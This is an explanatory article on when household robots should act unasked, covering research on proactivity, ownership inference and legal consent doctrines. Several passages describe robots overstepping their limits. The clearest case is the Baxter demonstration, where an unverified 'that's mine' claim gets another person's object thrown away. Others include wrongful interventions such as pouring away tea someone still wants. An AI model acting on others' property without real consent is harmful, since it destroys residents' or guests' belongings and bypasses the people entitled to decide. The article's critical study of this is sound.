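# When a robot or other embodied agent should act without being asked

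## What acting without being asked means

Unprompted assistance is help that a robot or software agent gives when nobody has set it a goal or told it what to do. The agent has to work out for itself whether something needs doing and whether it should be the one to do it. Roboticists usually call this proactivity. Researchers on human–computer interaction study the broader topic of mixed-initiative interaction, in which either the person or the machine may start the next step. The problem is most acute in the home, where much of the work is small jobs that people rarely bother to mention.

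Suppose Ana and Ben share a flat with a household robot, and Ben has left a mug half full of cold tea on the kitchen table. Nobody has said anything about it. The robot could leave the mug there, ask Ben about it, carry it to the sink without emptying it, or pour the tea away and wash the mug. Any of these could be sensible, depending on things the robot can't learn just by seeing the mug. Ben may have forgotten the tea, or he may like it cold and be coming back for it in five minutes. Ana may want the table.

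### What the robot does not know

In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) sort robot help by the information the robot lacks. The missing information may be the person's goal, such as setting the table for dinner, or the person's policy, meaning which action they take next given the goal and the state of the room.

A robot that knows both the person's goal and their policy, meaning how they will pursue that goal, gives what the researchers call reactive assistance, which takes no initiative. They expect such exact knowledge only in rigid settings like manufacturing, where the human steps follow a fixed order or no human is present. A robot that knows the goal but not the policy gives collaborative assistance. If Ana and the robot are clearing up after dinner together, the robot knows what the finished kitchen should look like, but it has to learn by watching whether Ana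 stacks everything first or washes as she goes. A robot that knows neither the goal nor the policy gives unprompted assistance. The reactive robot picks its action by a rule π_r(g, π_h, s, ξ), where g is the goal, π_h the person's policy, s the present state of the home and ξ the history of what has happened there. The rule for collaborative assistance omits π_h, and the rule for unprompted assistance also omits g, leaving π_r(s, ξ).

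A robot that acts without being asked can be wrong about whether there is a job to do, in addition to being wrong about how to do it, as an instructed robot can be.

The scheme's weakness is the word "goal". If Ana says "keep the kitchen tidy", the robot formally has a goal, but it is still unclear what it should do about the mug. Patel and Chernova acknowledge that goals vary in scope, from picking up an apple to making breakfast. In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid guided by the AI model GPT Astra cleaned up a kitchen it had never seen before. It made repeated trips across the room and chose its own actions and targets without a step-by-step script. But a person had already decided most of what it should do, telling it to gather the coffee bags in the middle and throw away the milk and juice cartons that had gone bad.

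### A test for initiative

A finer instrument comes from Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey that covers software agents as well as robots. Their test applies to a single action, judged against whatever instruction the agent has at that moment. The action counts as initiative if it meets four conditions:

1. The agent adds something that the instruction did not already imply: an occasion for help, a time to start, a sub-goal, a step to gather information, or a commitment to change something in the world.
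2. The agent had a real alternative, such as staying silent or simply carrying out the request.
3. It chose on the strength of its beliefs about what the person wants, the surroundings and the consequences.
4. Its objective includes a benefit that the person endorses, or a benefit to a task they share.

Choosing the wording or the route for a job that somebody has already requested does not qualify.

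If Ben programs the robot to clear the table at nine every evening, it isn't acting without being asked when it does so, even if nobody has spoken to it that evening. Ben's rule set both the time and the action. The robot doesn't decide anything itself or consider the circumstances, so it would take Ben's mug at nine even if he had just sat down with it.

Suppose Ana says "sort out the kitchen". The robot could start on everything it sees, guessing that she meant half-full mugs too, or it could ask. If it compares the two options and decides to ask, that counts as acting without being asked, even though it has only asked a question. The question doesn't count if the designers make the robot ask it before every job, or if no answer would change what the robot does next. Tang and colleagues also exclude an alarm that a protocol requires the agent to raise, because the agent can't choose to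 stay silent.

Initiative in this sense covers more than unprompted assistance. Ana's vague request still gives the robot a goal of sorts, so by asking a clarifying question the robot takes initiative within a job that she started. In *Two ways to make your robot proactive*, Buyukgoz and colleagues (2022) use a narrower definition, calling a robot proactive only when it acts on its own initiative, in anticipation, and without an explicit goal. Their everyday example is a person who sees a flatmate getting ready for a hike in a rainy area and suggests checking the forecast. A robot could give the same advice by recognising what the flatmate intends, or by predicting a future state that the flatmate would dislike.

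Tang and colleagues sort everything an agent might do into four options: stay silent, ask, assist or act. To assist is to offer something the person can turn down, such as a suggestion or a draft. To act is to change something in the outside world. Remarking that the tea has gone cold is therefore assistance, while carrying the mug to the sink and washing it are both actions, though the person would probably mind the carrying much less than the washing. Silence counts as a choice because a robot that waits can keep watching and still step in later. The options don't run neatly from timid to bold, since a question takes up the person's attention and a suggestion can steer what the person decides.

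### Two ways to get it wrong

A robot that watches a home passes through many decision moments, points at which it could step in or do nothing. Most of them call for no action. A wrongful intervention is an unrequested action that the robot should not have taken, or took too early, or carried too far. A clear example is washing a mug while a resident is still drinking from it. A milder one is pouring away the resident's tea when they would only have welcomed a clear table. A missed intervention is a failure to act when help was warranted and permitted, such as leaving an abandoned mug on the table until mold grows in it.

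Reducing one error tends to raise the other, because both depend on the same threshold for acting. The robot cannot see whether Ben has finished. At best, it can estimate the probability that he wants this particular help, called the need probability. It acts when this estimate exceeds the action threshold, the need probability above which acting has higher expected value than the alternatives.

An invented example shows the tradeoff. Over 100 evenings with a mug on the table, the robot estimates the probability that Ben wants it washed at 0.9 on 40 evenings, 0.6 on another 40 and 0.2 on the last 20. If those estimates are accurate, Ben wants the mug washed on 36, 24 and 4 of those evenings respectively.

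| Action threshold | Evenings the robot washes the mug | Wrongful interventions | Missed interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 4 | 28 |

The stricter robot takes away sixteen fewer cups of tea that Ben still wants, but it leaves him twenty-four more dirty mugs. To reduce both mistakes, it needs better evidence about Ben, such as that he never goes back to a cup after ten at night. It also should not use the same threshold for every kind of help. Tang and colleagues point out that two actions equally likely to be needed can differ in value if one is riskier to carry out.

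Patel and Chernova used a cut-off of this kind in simulated households, where a robot moved objects to the places where it predicted the person would want them. They counted how many human actions the robot saved and how many it disturbed. They settled on a confidence cut-off of just 0.1, which saved the most actions while disturbing relatively few. That figure should not be generalized far, because each move also had to pass checks on timing and past acceptance, and the worst outcome they counted was extra work for the person, not breakage.

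One of the two errors is also easier to notice. Ben complains if the robot wrongly empties the mug, but if it wrongly leaves the mug alone, it gets no complaint and may never learn that he wanted help. Tang and colleagues warn that an agent which learns only from visible reactions will come to favour moments when people readily say yes, and will overlook other people who could have used the help. Measuring only accuracy also makes inaction look better than it is. If help is due at 2 of every 100 decision moments, a robot that never acts is right 98% of the time.

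### What a body adds

A software agent can make both errors too, but its designers can often limit the harm from the first. They can let it work in a sandbox, show the person a preview and roll the change back afterwards, though even a clean undo takes somebody's time. Fewer of these safeguards are available in a kitchen. Ben can fetch a mug back from the sink, but he can't recover the tea, or the mug if it breaks on the way. Engineers are still working on breakage. 1X has given the hands of its home humanoid, NEO, tactile sensing and force control, yet Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, still names crushed glassware as the hard part.

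A robot also takes up space and can disturb people even when it does the right chore. Patel and Chernova mention a robot that gets in the way of somebody in a hurry or interrupts a phone call. Timing also matters more, because physical help that arrives late may be useless. Misreading the scene leads directly to a wrong movement.

Patel and Chernova build their basic model around one person and treat that person's values as the standard. In a home with several people, the robot has to learn what each of them wants and keep some order of control or ownership for when they conflict. For example, Ana's wish for a clear table does not settle what the robot should do with Ben's tea. Relatives, caregivers, doctors and the law may add other limits.

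One advantage of embodiment is that a household robot acts within a much narrower sphere than a general-purpose chatbot. Patel and Chernova therefore expect that it can get to know its own users in detail, including whether they wear shoes indoors. This would require the robot to stay in one home for a long time, so a robot on its first visit would benefit little.

### Why people want it, and what exists

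These risks have to be weighed against the work of giving instructions. Someone has to notice the mug, decide that it should go, tell the robot and perhaps check afterwards, when it would have been quicker to carry the mug to the sink themselves. Patel and Chernova argue that instructing every action does not scale. They cite Daminger's 2019 article on the cognitive side of household labor for the point that handing out tasks can itself be a burden, and Eldén and Anving's 2019 work on nannies and au pairs in Sweden for the idea that the ideal helper identifies needs and acts without being asked. They also report user studies in which people preferred a robot that learns their habits by observation to one that needs constant instruction.

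The research on domestic work concerns human helpers, who can already recognize a half-drunk cup of tea. People can also dislike giving orders without wanting a helper to take as much initiative as possible. Buyukgoz and colleagues cite a 2019 study of a robotic shopping assistant in which Peng and colleagues found that users preferred medium proactivity to either high or low. Public enthusiasm for home robots is even weaker evidence that people want robots to act unasked. When a company in Wuhan announced a free household trial, it received more than 2,000 messages from people who wanted to sign up, according to People's Daily Online's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026). One came from a couple, both 75, who struggled with cooking and cleaning. They wanted the chores done, and a robot that waits for orders might have suited them.

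As of late 2026 such robots are only starting to enter homes, and people still steer many of them. The Wuhan company, Hubei Giga World Robot, planned to place 100 humanoids in ordinary households from the third quarter of the year. In late July, Tau Robotics began offering humanoid cleaning in San Francisco at $30 an hour. Its chief executive said that AI cannot yet fully control a humanoid, so a person operates the robot from a central location with AI assistance (ABC News, *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots*, 2026). By early November Tau had completed only a couple hundred cleanings, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026). The company said the robot could already vacuum and mop without human help. On a reporter's second booking, it left taps dripping and knocked things over.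 A local rival, Gatsby, charges $150 a visit and uses no live operator, according to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*. NEO, at $20,000 or $499 a month, was due in American homes at the end of 2026, with operators steering it at first (Mielnik, *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, 2026). Tau's operators choose when the robot may do a task on its own (Maxam, *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*, 2026), so on a Tau visit a person at a console would decide what to do about Ben's mug.

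## Working out whose things they are

A robot's camera can show a half-full mug on the kitchen table with nobody sitting near it, but not that the mug is Ben's. *Exploring the first possessor bias in children* describes the links between people and property as invisible, and they also change as people give, sell and swap things. The robot still needs some idea of who owns the mug. If it is Ben's, the robot should ask Ben about it. If it came with the flat, Ana can answer just as well. If a friend of Ana's left it behind last night, putting it away in the cupboard could mean that nobody finds it again.

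Tests of household robots often provide ownership information rather than requiring the robot to work it out. *PersONAL* (2025), a benchmark for finding a particular person's belongings, supplies a written description of who owns what. In the tidying tasks of *RobotAgentBench* (2026), a "household memory" lists where belongings go and how to sort the waste. This is reasonable for testing navigation or tidying, but a robot in a real home won't have such a description.

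### One reprimand, three lessons

Researchers still compare later work on the problem with *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018). In one of its examples, a cleaning robot reaches for a mug that looks unused, intending to take it to the sink. Somebody says "Don't, that's Casey's!" This single remark gives the robot an ownership claim (the mug is Casey's), a negative permission (don't pick up this mug), and a norm (don't pick it up *because* it is Casey's, which has consequences for Casey's other things).

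The system stores ownership, permissions and norms separately. For every object, it keeps a probability of ownership for each person. These can add up to more than 1, so a kettle can belong fully to both Ana and Ben. A database holds the permissions for particular objects. The norms are short logical rules such as "forbid trash if ownedBy any", which means the robot may not throw away anything that belongs to somebody. Because ownership is uncertain, the robot may also be unsure whether a rule applies. If it is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to the one person it knows, the rule against throwing the wallet away has a strength of 0.75, and the robot obeys if that is above a threshold set by the user.

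The robot can also reason backwards, from a prohibition to an owner, with Bayes' rule:

P(A owns it | action forbidden) = P(action forbidden | A owns it) × P(A owns it) / P(action forbidden)

Suppose a robot assigns a probability of 0.5 to Ben owning a mug and 0.3 to Ana owning it, and treats the two as independent. Its only rule is not to throw away things that someone owns. The probability that throwing away the mug is forbidden is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65. Now Ana says "don't throw that away" and gives no reason. Ben's probability rises to 0.5/0.65, about 0.77, and Ana's to 0.3/0.65, about 0.46. So the robot learns that the mug is probably somebody's, even though Ana didn't mention an owner. But the formula doesn't account for who spoke, and most people would take Ana's objection as a hint that the mug is hers.

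Sometimes the right explanation is a rule the robot hasn't learned yet. As a rough test, Tan and colleagues' robot looks for new rules if more than 10% of the permissions it has received conflict with its current rules, and otherwise revises its beliefs about owners. To learn a rule from a single prohibition, it starts with a rule that forbids the action on everything, then adds conditions (the object belongs to someone, is red, lies in a certain area) until the rule covers the forbidden object and as few permitted ones as possible. When it is told that something is allowed, it adds an exception to whichever rule had forbidden it. It may narrow a rule that a person states outright but doesn't widen it, because "Don't touch my stuff!" often means "while I'm using it" and almost never means "don't touch anybody's stuff".

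If nobody has mentioned an object, the robot infers its owner by comparing it with objects whose owners it knows. It uses position, colour and how recently each person handled each object.

Tan and colleagues filmed three demonstrations on Baxter, a two-armed robot. In the first, a user asks Baxter to clear the workspace, then stops it with "No Baxter, that's mine!" as it tries to throw away a red object. Baxter finishes the job without touching the other red objects, which it correctly predicts are also the user's. In the second, a newcomer orders Baxter to throw away an object that belongs to the first user. Baxter refuses and apologises. The newcomer then claims to be the sole owner and repeats the order, and Baxter throws the object away. In the third, Baxter already knows who owns which block. After being told that three owned blocks are off limits and that it may pick up an unowned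 one, it infers that it may not pick up owned blocks and refuses to pick up another.

The second scene shows that Baxter never checks claims of ownership, so anyone who says "that's mine" can get somebody else's property thrown away.

The videos come with no success rate. The accuracy figures are from a simulation with 20 coloured blocks. Three agents owned five blocks each, and the other five had no owner. When the system was given the permissions for every block and knew the owners for certain, the rules it learned predicted 99.5% of permissions correctly. When it was given permissions for a quarter of the blocks and had only a vague idea of the owners, the rules predicted 76% correctly, compared with 58% for assuming that everything is allowed. After learning the owners of half the blocks, the system identified the owners of the other half with about 90% accuracy. When it had to throw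 away every block it was allowed to, with a correction after each error, it made 6.3 mistakes over the 20 blocks, compared with 15 for a robot with no rules. Each agent's blocks lay close together, which made the owners easier to guess than they would be on a shared kitchen table.

### Does the person who uses a thing own it?

An obvious way for a robot to guess who owns a mug is to watch who picks it up. *Whose Is This?* (Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with the paper's own system, COIN, which combines records of use with questions. The researchers simulated a home with a father, a mother and a son, using seven days of activity from HOMER, a dataset of household routines that Patel and Chernova built to predict where objects will go. Those seven days contained 3,425 events involving 34 objects. HOMER doesn't record who owns each object, so the researchers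 assigned owners by hand and had non-owners occasionally borrow some of the objects.

COIN gives a language model (GPT-4o) a summary of who has used the object and how, what is near it, which objects look like it, and each person's role in the family. The model returns a score between 0 and 1 for each person, and the scores needn't add up to 1. COIN treats an object as shared by a group of people if each of them scores at least 0.80, is within 0.08 of the top score, and is at least 0.20 above the highest scorer outside the group.

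A language model's score of 0.7 doesn't mean that it is right 70% of the time, so COIN uses conformal prediction to set a cut-off from cases with known owners. For each of those cases, it computes 1 minus the highest score that any true owner received, then chooses q so that about 80% of the results are no higher than q. For a new object, everyone who scores at least 1 − q stays on the list of plausible owners. If q were 0.4, the cut-off would be 0.6, so Ana with 0.70 and Ben with 0.65 would both stay. The object's uncertainty is 1 minus the average score on the list, here 0.325. The robot asks about the most uncertain object, uses the answer to re-estimate the others, and repeats. It stops once its uncertainty about every object is about as low as in the most confident 5% of the known cases.

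Hashimoto and colleagues state that the list contains all the true owners at least 80% of the time. But their formula uses only the best-scoring true owner, so it supports only the weaker claim that the list contains at least one of them that often. For a kettle that Ana and Ben share, the list could leave Ana out.

The table gives the share of objects for which each method named exactly the right owner or owners.

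| Kind of object | Last person to use it | Most frequent user | COIN, with questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used only by its owner | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Sometimes borrowed | 60% | 73% | 99% |
| Shared | 11% | 11% | 100% |
| All 34 objects | 59% | 65% | 99% |

The scores are a little unfair to the shortcuts, which can name only one person and so fail on anything with several owners. Naming the most frequent user failed only for this reason, even on borrowed things, and the person named was always an owner. Naming the last user picked a non-owner for about 13% of the borrowed objects. So in this simulation, frequent use was good evidence that a person owned a thing, but not that they were its only owner. It may be weaker evidence of ownership in a real home, since the simulated non-owners borrowed things only occasionally and a real borrower can keep a mug for weeks.

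COIN's 99% accuracy is also less impressive than it looks. It took an average of 28.4 questions to settle 34 objects, fewer than six short of asking about every object. Without questions its accuracy was 57%, slightly worse than always naming the most frequent user. ActOwL, an earlier system that also asks questions, needed 19.7 and reached 67%. COIN's result mostly shows that people know who owns their things and will tell a robot that asks. It needed so many questions partly because its stopping rule is strict and partly because it asked about things like the sofa and the bed, which common sense would have marked as shared.

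### Learning by watching

The robot in *COOL* (Huber, Hammele and Pirk, 2026) works out who owns what without asking questions. It is a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot that moves around a building and records who does what with which object, where and when. It recognises the same person or backpack from one day to the next by comparing numerical descriptions of faces, bodies and objects. A vision-language model labels what the person is doing. Drinking from a mug or picking it up counts as stronger evidence of ownership than holding it, and being in the same room counts for very little.

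The robot does not store a fixed owner for each object. When somebody says "find my bottle", a language model uses the evidence to classify the bottle as belonging to a particular person, shared, or of unknown ownership. Repeated direct use by one person suggests that they own it, and use by several people suggests that it is shared. If the evidence is thin or conflicting, the owner is classed as unknown. A second program chooses where the robot should wait, favouring rooms where people often handle things and rooms the robot hasn't checked lately.

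The office test used 10 hours of ordinary activity with 10 people and 20 objects in four rooms. The robot then did five kinds of task, ten times each, and succeeded in 90 to 100% of runs, depending on the kind. One kind only required it to drive to a named room. In the four that depended on ownership, such as going to the right one of two similar backpacks, it succeeded in 37 of 40 runs. Success meant stopping within a metre of the right object, and the team had loaded the robot's memory with the observations each task needed. The result is encouraging for fetching things, but the robot never had to decide whether to handle anything.

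The system was less accurate on harder material. On three hours of sitcom footage, where characters pass things around and change clothes, it answered 84% of 30 ownership questions correctly. When Huber and colleagues swapped people's identities at a rate of 50%, accuracy fell to 50%. The system got a perfect ownership score on a separate, synthetic test, but that test had only five ownership questions. Without its records of people handling objects, it got only a third of them right, which suggests the records helped.

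### Learning by being told

*EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) instead has people teach the robot. The person wears smart glasses that share their view with it. The system picks out an object the person is handling, looks up household jobs that involve such an object, and works out which personal facts would change how the robot should do those jobs. For a cup, these might be whose it is, what they drink from it and whether others may use it. The system skips facts it already has and questions the person recently declined to answer. It scores each remaining gap from 0 to 2 for relevance to the current activity and from 0 to 2 for usefulness, multiplies the two scores, and asks about the gap with the highest product. A zero on either score rules a question out. The system stores an answer like "I only use this cup for water" with the speaker's name and keeps the restriction "only".

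Hu and colleagues had 18 people tidy three sets of five objects in a mock home. In one round the participants decided what to teach the robot, in another the robot asked questions afterwards, and in a third it asked during the tidying. It could ask at most three questions per object. On a seven-point scale, the burden of keeping track of what the robot still had to be taught averaged 4.67 when participants led, 2.87 with questions afterwards and 2.72 with questions during the task. People don't necessarily know what a robot needs to be taught, even about their own belongings. Overall workload was around 3 in every round. Eleven of the 18 participants gave questions during the task their top ranking.

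The study didn't measure whether the robot ended up with correct facts, which would have been hard because the participants were only pretending to own the objects. One participant complained that the robot's reply, "Okay, I've remembered it", didn't make clear what it had remembered. This matters for ownership because a robot that hears "that's Ben's" and applies it to the wrong mug will confidently treat that mug as Ben's from then on.

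### Borrowed, given, abandoned, left behind

Gifts and loans are hard to handle because they can look identical. Suppose Ana gives Ben her old mug. COIN's summary of use covers the past year, so it would still identify Ana as the owner for months. Hashimoto and colleagues leave long-term changes of ownership to future work. COOL gives weight to recent use, so it would identify Ben as the owner sooner, but it would also do so if he had only borrowed the mug and was slow to return it. Tan and colleagues' rules cannot express a loan.

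Whether something is a gift or a loan usually depends on what people said. Young children already use this kind of evidence. According to *Who Is the Rightful Owner?*, two-year-olds attribute a toy to the person who claims it, and three-year-olds can reason that it belongs to whoever gives others permission to play with it. If Ben asks Ana "can I use your mug?", his question is better evidence of who owns it than a week of watching him drink from it. A robot could listen for such remarks, but this would further reduce people's privacy.

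Abandoned things are harder still. People tend to think that an object without an owner belongs to whoever first possessed it. *Chinese preschoolers' ownership reasoning based on first possession heuristic* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2021) compares that cue with the labour someone had put in, using stories about discovered objects that nobody had owned before. First possession helps with a shell on a beach, but nearly everything in a flat has had an owner from the start. If Ben hasn't used his mug for three weeks, he may have been away, so the disuse doesn't show that he has given it up.

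Guests' belongings may go unprotected. COIN chooses an owner from a fixed list of residents. If a resident answers that the scarf on the chair belongs to somebody who isn't on the list, COIN is normally instructed to mark every resident on the list as not the owner. In Tan and colleagues' system, the rule against throwing away owned things covers only people the robot knows about, and the robot may do anything no rule forbids. A robot that combined these two designs would treat a guest's scarf as unowned and be allowed to throw it away.

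A robot can't tell whether something is rubbish from the type of object alone. Tan and colleagues point out that it should throw away an empty drink can but not an unopened one. *Details Make a Difference* (2024) also bases the robot's plan on the state of the object. If the robot is told to clear the table and discard leftovers, it should pour out a bowl of soup and put the bowl in the dishwasher, but if it is told only to clear the table, it should leave anything that contains food. By that standard, the robot should leave Ben's half-full mug where it is even if someone directly asks it to clear up.

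*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) gives an example of similar caution when nobody has asked for anything. An agent called Thea waits until a desk is unoccupied, checks the cleaning rules, sends a notification and puts an empty juice bottle in the bin. It leaves the laptop, the power bank and anything whose state is uncertain. This is only one example, and some people do keep empty bottles to refill, but the rule Thea follows is still sound. An agent should not discard an object just because it is lying there.

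### What watching and asking cost

Watching requires no effort from the residents, but it does require a detailed record of their lives. COOL stores text and numerical descriptions instead of images. Those descriptions can still identify people, so Huber and colleagues obtained consent from everyone in the study. They recommend that anyone using such a robot in a shared space also limit what it collects, how long it keeps the data and who can see them. In a home, visitors such as the plumber and Ana's friends would also have to consent.

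Asking takes time and patience. Participants in the EgoAsk study rated questions during the task as more interruptive than questions afterwards (3.20 against 2.28), though the evidence for a real difference is weak. But questions afterwards made people think back to what they had done with each object. Asking also doesn't avoid the privacy problem when it depends on a camera in the person's glasses. One participant wanted the data processed locally and "not uploaded to the company's databases".

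Hashimoto and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between watching residents and asking them. Without the records of use, COIN needed 32.5 questions instead of 28.4 to reach the same accuracy, so logging a family's movements saved about four questions. The logs also improved the robot's early guesses, which helps if residents stop answering halfway. But most people would probably rather answer four more questions than have a robot log every cup they lift. For ownership, at least, asking seems better, with watching reserved for things that have moved or changed hands since the last answer.

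When the robot can't tell who owns an object, it should record the owner as "unknown" and keep that label separate from "belongs to nobody". If it confuses the two, it may throw away something like the guest's scarf. Until somebody identifies the owner, the safe default is to leave the object where it is or, if it is blocking something, to move it a short way within plain sight. The robot should wait to empty it, throw it out or put it in a cupboard. When the robot asks about an object, it should record who answered. Then, if someone else later says "no, that's mine", it can ask both people instead of immediately changing the owner, as Baxter did.

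The drawback is that on its first day the robot doesn't know who owns anything, so it would touch nothing and be no use. Residents can shorten this stage by giving it general rules instead of facts about single objects. Tan and colleagues' system could already accept such rules. "Everything in this cupboard is shared" and "leave whatever is on Ben's desk" would together cover dozens of objects.

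## What counts as permission

Once the robot knows that the mug is Ben's, it knows whom to ask, but not whether it may wash the mug. Ben may have agreed to that tonight or last month. He may have said nothing but acted as if he wouldn't mind. Or the subject may never have come up.

### Four kinds of consent

Explicit consent is a yes to a particular act, as when the robot asks "shall I wash this?" and Ben says yes. Standing consent is a yes given in advance to a class of acts, such as "wash any mug you find in the sink". Implied consent is willingness Ben shows through his actions, for example by putting his mug among the dirty plates while the robot is washing up. Presumed consent is consent Ben hasn't given but surely would have if asked. For example, the robot shuts a window while he is asleep because rain is blowing through it onto his books.

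In a 2019 draft of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Torts*, a summary of US common law, Kenneth Simons and his fellow reporters advised courts to stop using the phrase "implied consent". Some courts had used it for willingness shown by conduct, some for a mistaken belief that the person was willing, and some for cases in which the person had objected. A robot's designers could make the same mistake. If its software treats everything short of a refusal as "implied" consent, it will give a habit Ben merely tolerates the same weight as a gesture he made on purpose.

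Presumed consent needs the most care. According to *A New Framework for Understanding Consent in Tort Law* (Simons, 2026), a person may sometimes act without asking someone who is asleep, unconscious or merely surprised, provided there is no reason to believe that they would have refused if asked. Meeting that condition isn't always enough. Ben probably wouldn't refuse a clean mug, but if he is in the next room, the robot can just ask him.

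A helper can also honestly mistake a gesture for consent. In *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, Simons illustrates this with O'Brien v. Cunard Steamship, in which a ship's surgeon vaccinated a passenger who had held out her arm. Most American courts would protect the surgeon if he reasonably believed that she was willing. Similarly, if the robot holds up Ben's mug while he is nodding along to somebody on the phone, it may mistake the nod for permission. A human helper who misread that nod would probably be forgiven, but there is no settled standard for what a robot ought to have noticed.

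Simons treats actual consent as a state of mind that a person need not express. In his example, an escape artist announces that anyone may punch him in the stomach at a certain time and place, and a rival who never heard the announcement does so. On this view, the rival behaved badly but did not wrong the escape artist. In *Moral Risk & Communicating Consent*, Bolinger describes the same position using a borrowed mug. The owner's unspoken consent can make the borrowing permissible, but the borrower is still to blame without good reason to believe the owner consents. Blame is the main concern for a robot. Ben may be glad that a robot emptied and cleaned his mug, but if it did so without evidence of his consent, it will also empty the mug of someone who still wants their tea.

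Silence can count as consent, but only if people know what it will be taken to mean. Simons borrows an example in which the chair of a board meeting proposes next Thursday as a date, asks for objections and hears none. The silence can count as consent there because everyone in the room heard the question. If a robot tells a man wearing headphones "I'll wash this in five minutes unless you say no," it can't take his silence as consent, because he may not have heard.

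### How far a yes reaches

Consent to one act does not carry over to the next. American courts may hold a person liable for going beyond what somebody agreed to, according to CALI's *Defenses Against the Intentional Torts*, an open casebook chapter, and the difficult disputes are often about where the agreement stopped. Implied consent has limits too, as the Hawaiian court found in Noguchi v. Nakamura (1982), one of the cases collected by Geisinger (2021), in *Does Saying “Yes” Always Make It Right?*

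Permission roughly covers the act a person named and the steps they would have had in mind when they named it. If Ben tells the robot to do the washing up after dinner, that covers plates and empty glasses. It doesn't obviously cover the half-full mug, because washing the mug means pouring away the tea, and Ben was thinking about dirty dishes, not drinks. If he points at the mug and says "wash that", he has also given permission to pour away the tea, because he can see it and the mug can't be washed without emptying it. He would not have given permission to empty the mug if it turned out to hold his contact lenses. Throwing out the mug because it has a chip is a separate act and needs separate permission.

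The robot should not skip all this and do whatever Ben would want, and an illustration in the older Restatement, which Simons discusses, shows why. A patient agrees to an operation on his nose. The surgeon also removes his tonsils without asking, and it turns out that the patient had wanted them out but forgot to mention it. Under the Restatement, the surgeon is not liable. Simons finds this troubling because doctors who escape liability through lucky guesses have less reason to ask. A robot maker whose product usually guesses well would likewise have less reason to make it ask.

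### People who never agreed

Ana bought the robot and accepted its terms of use. Ben lives with her and may never have accepted them. Buying the robot gave Ana authority over it, and she can let it handle her own things, but she can't give it permission to handle Ben's mug. For things they share, a workable rule would let either of them permit ordinary use, such as boiling the kettle, but require both to agree before the robot throws the kettle away.

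A guest has agreed to even less. By staying for dinner, she may have implicitly agreed to let the robot clear her plate, since any host would do that. But she hasn't agreed to let it go through her coat pockets to silence a ringing phone, and neither Ana nor Ben can give that permission for her.

A robot has to consider both what children may allow and what others may allow on their behalf. Geisinger cites a 1986 Florida case, Hernandez v. K-Mart, in which the court held that a minor could not consent on behalf of his mother, since she hadn't authorised him and was able to answer for herself. So a six-year-old's "you can throw Mum's papers away" doesn't count as permission. The American Law Institute's draft lets someone with legal authority consent for a person who lacks the capacity to do so. A parent can therefore tell the robot to tidy a child's room, though this legal authority doesn't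 fully settle what the robot should do with a half-built Lego castle. A child's refusal deserves more weight than a child's permission, because very little is lost if the robot stops when a four-year-old shouts "no!"

### The law on meddling

In American law, the claim that best fits unwanted handling of somebody's mug is trespass to chattels, a chattel being a movable thing. Under sections 217 and 218 of the *Restatement 2d on Torts*, a person commits it by intentionally taking the thing from whoever possesses it, or by using or meddling with it. But the meddler is liable only on one of these conditions:

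- they dispossess the other person;
- they impair the thing's condition, quality or value;
- they deprive the possessor of its use for a substantial time;
- they cause the possessor bodily harm, or harm some person or thing in which the possessor has a legally protected interest.

This allows a lot of meddling. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former Intel engineer had sent six mass emails over 21 months to as many as 35,000 company addresses, the last of them after Intel told him to stop. The Supreme Court of California found no trespass because the messages neither damaged the computers nor impaired their functioning. It quoted a standard treatise, which says that people who touch another's horse or sit in another's car without doing harm owe no damages. The possessor is protected instead by the right to use reasonable force to keep the property safe, so Ben may take his mug back from the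 robot's gripper.

By this standard, carrying the mug to the sink is harmless. Pouring away the tea destroys something worth a few cents. Putting a guest's scarf in a cupboard where she can't find it all winter could deprive her of its use for a substantial time. Under this doctrine, a household robot could rearrange everything Ana and Ben own every night without owing them anything. The Restatement's commentary hints at a stricter view by making an exception for things like another person's toothbrush. Brady and Stern also suggest, in *Analog Analogies*, that intention and custom could give courts firmer grounds for recognising harm in unwanted contact with things. Custom would suit a home, because most people feel very differently about having their diary moved than their mug.

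Legal systems descended from Roman law have a doctrine, negotiorum gestio, for well-meaning volunteers who manage another person's affairs without a mandate. *Management of Another's Affairs without a Mandate (Negotiorum Gestio)* (Jansen, 2012) describes its basic idea as a relationship resembling a contract between two people who never made one. According to Hunter, in *Necessitous Intervention with Special Reference to Preservation of Property*, the Roman rule allowed someone who believed in good faith that an absent friend's interests would suffer from neglect to step in and recover reasonable expenses. English common law traditionally refuses claims for these expenses.

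The German Civil Code has a detailed modern version in sections 677 to 687, *Agency without specific authorisation*. Section 677 requires volunteers to act as the other person's interests demand, in view of that person's real or presumed will. Under section 678, volunteers who take the matter on against that will, and should have realised it, must pay for the resulting damage even if they are not otherwise at fault. Suppose Ana knows that Ben still wants his cold tea but carries the mug to the sink anyway, and it breaks when a visitor bumps into her. She is liable even though she was holding it carefully, because she shouldn't have been carrying it.

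Under section 680, volunteers who are trying to avert an imminent danger to the other person are liable only for intent and gross negligence. Section 679 lets volunteers disregard the other person's objection, but only where a duty in the public interest or a statutory duty of support would otherwise go unmet. A robot designer could copy section 681 almost word for word. It requires volunteers to notify the other person as soon as they can and, unless delay would be dangerous, wait for a decision.

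The remaining sections deal mostly with money and mistakes. Under section 683, volunteers can claim their expenses if the intervention matched the other person's interest and will. If it didn't, section 684 limits their claim to what the other person gained, unless that person later approves the intervention. Section 687 excludes people who thought the affair was their own, so if Ana washes Ben's mug believing it is hers, these rules don't apply.

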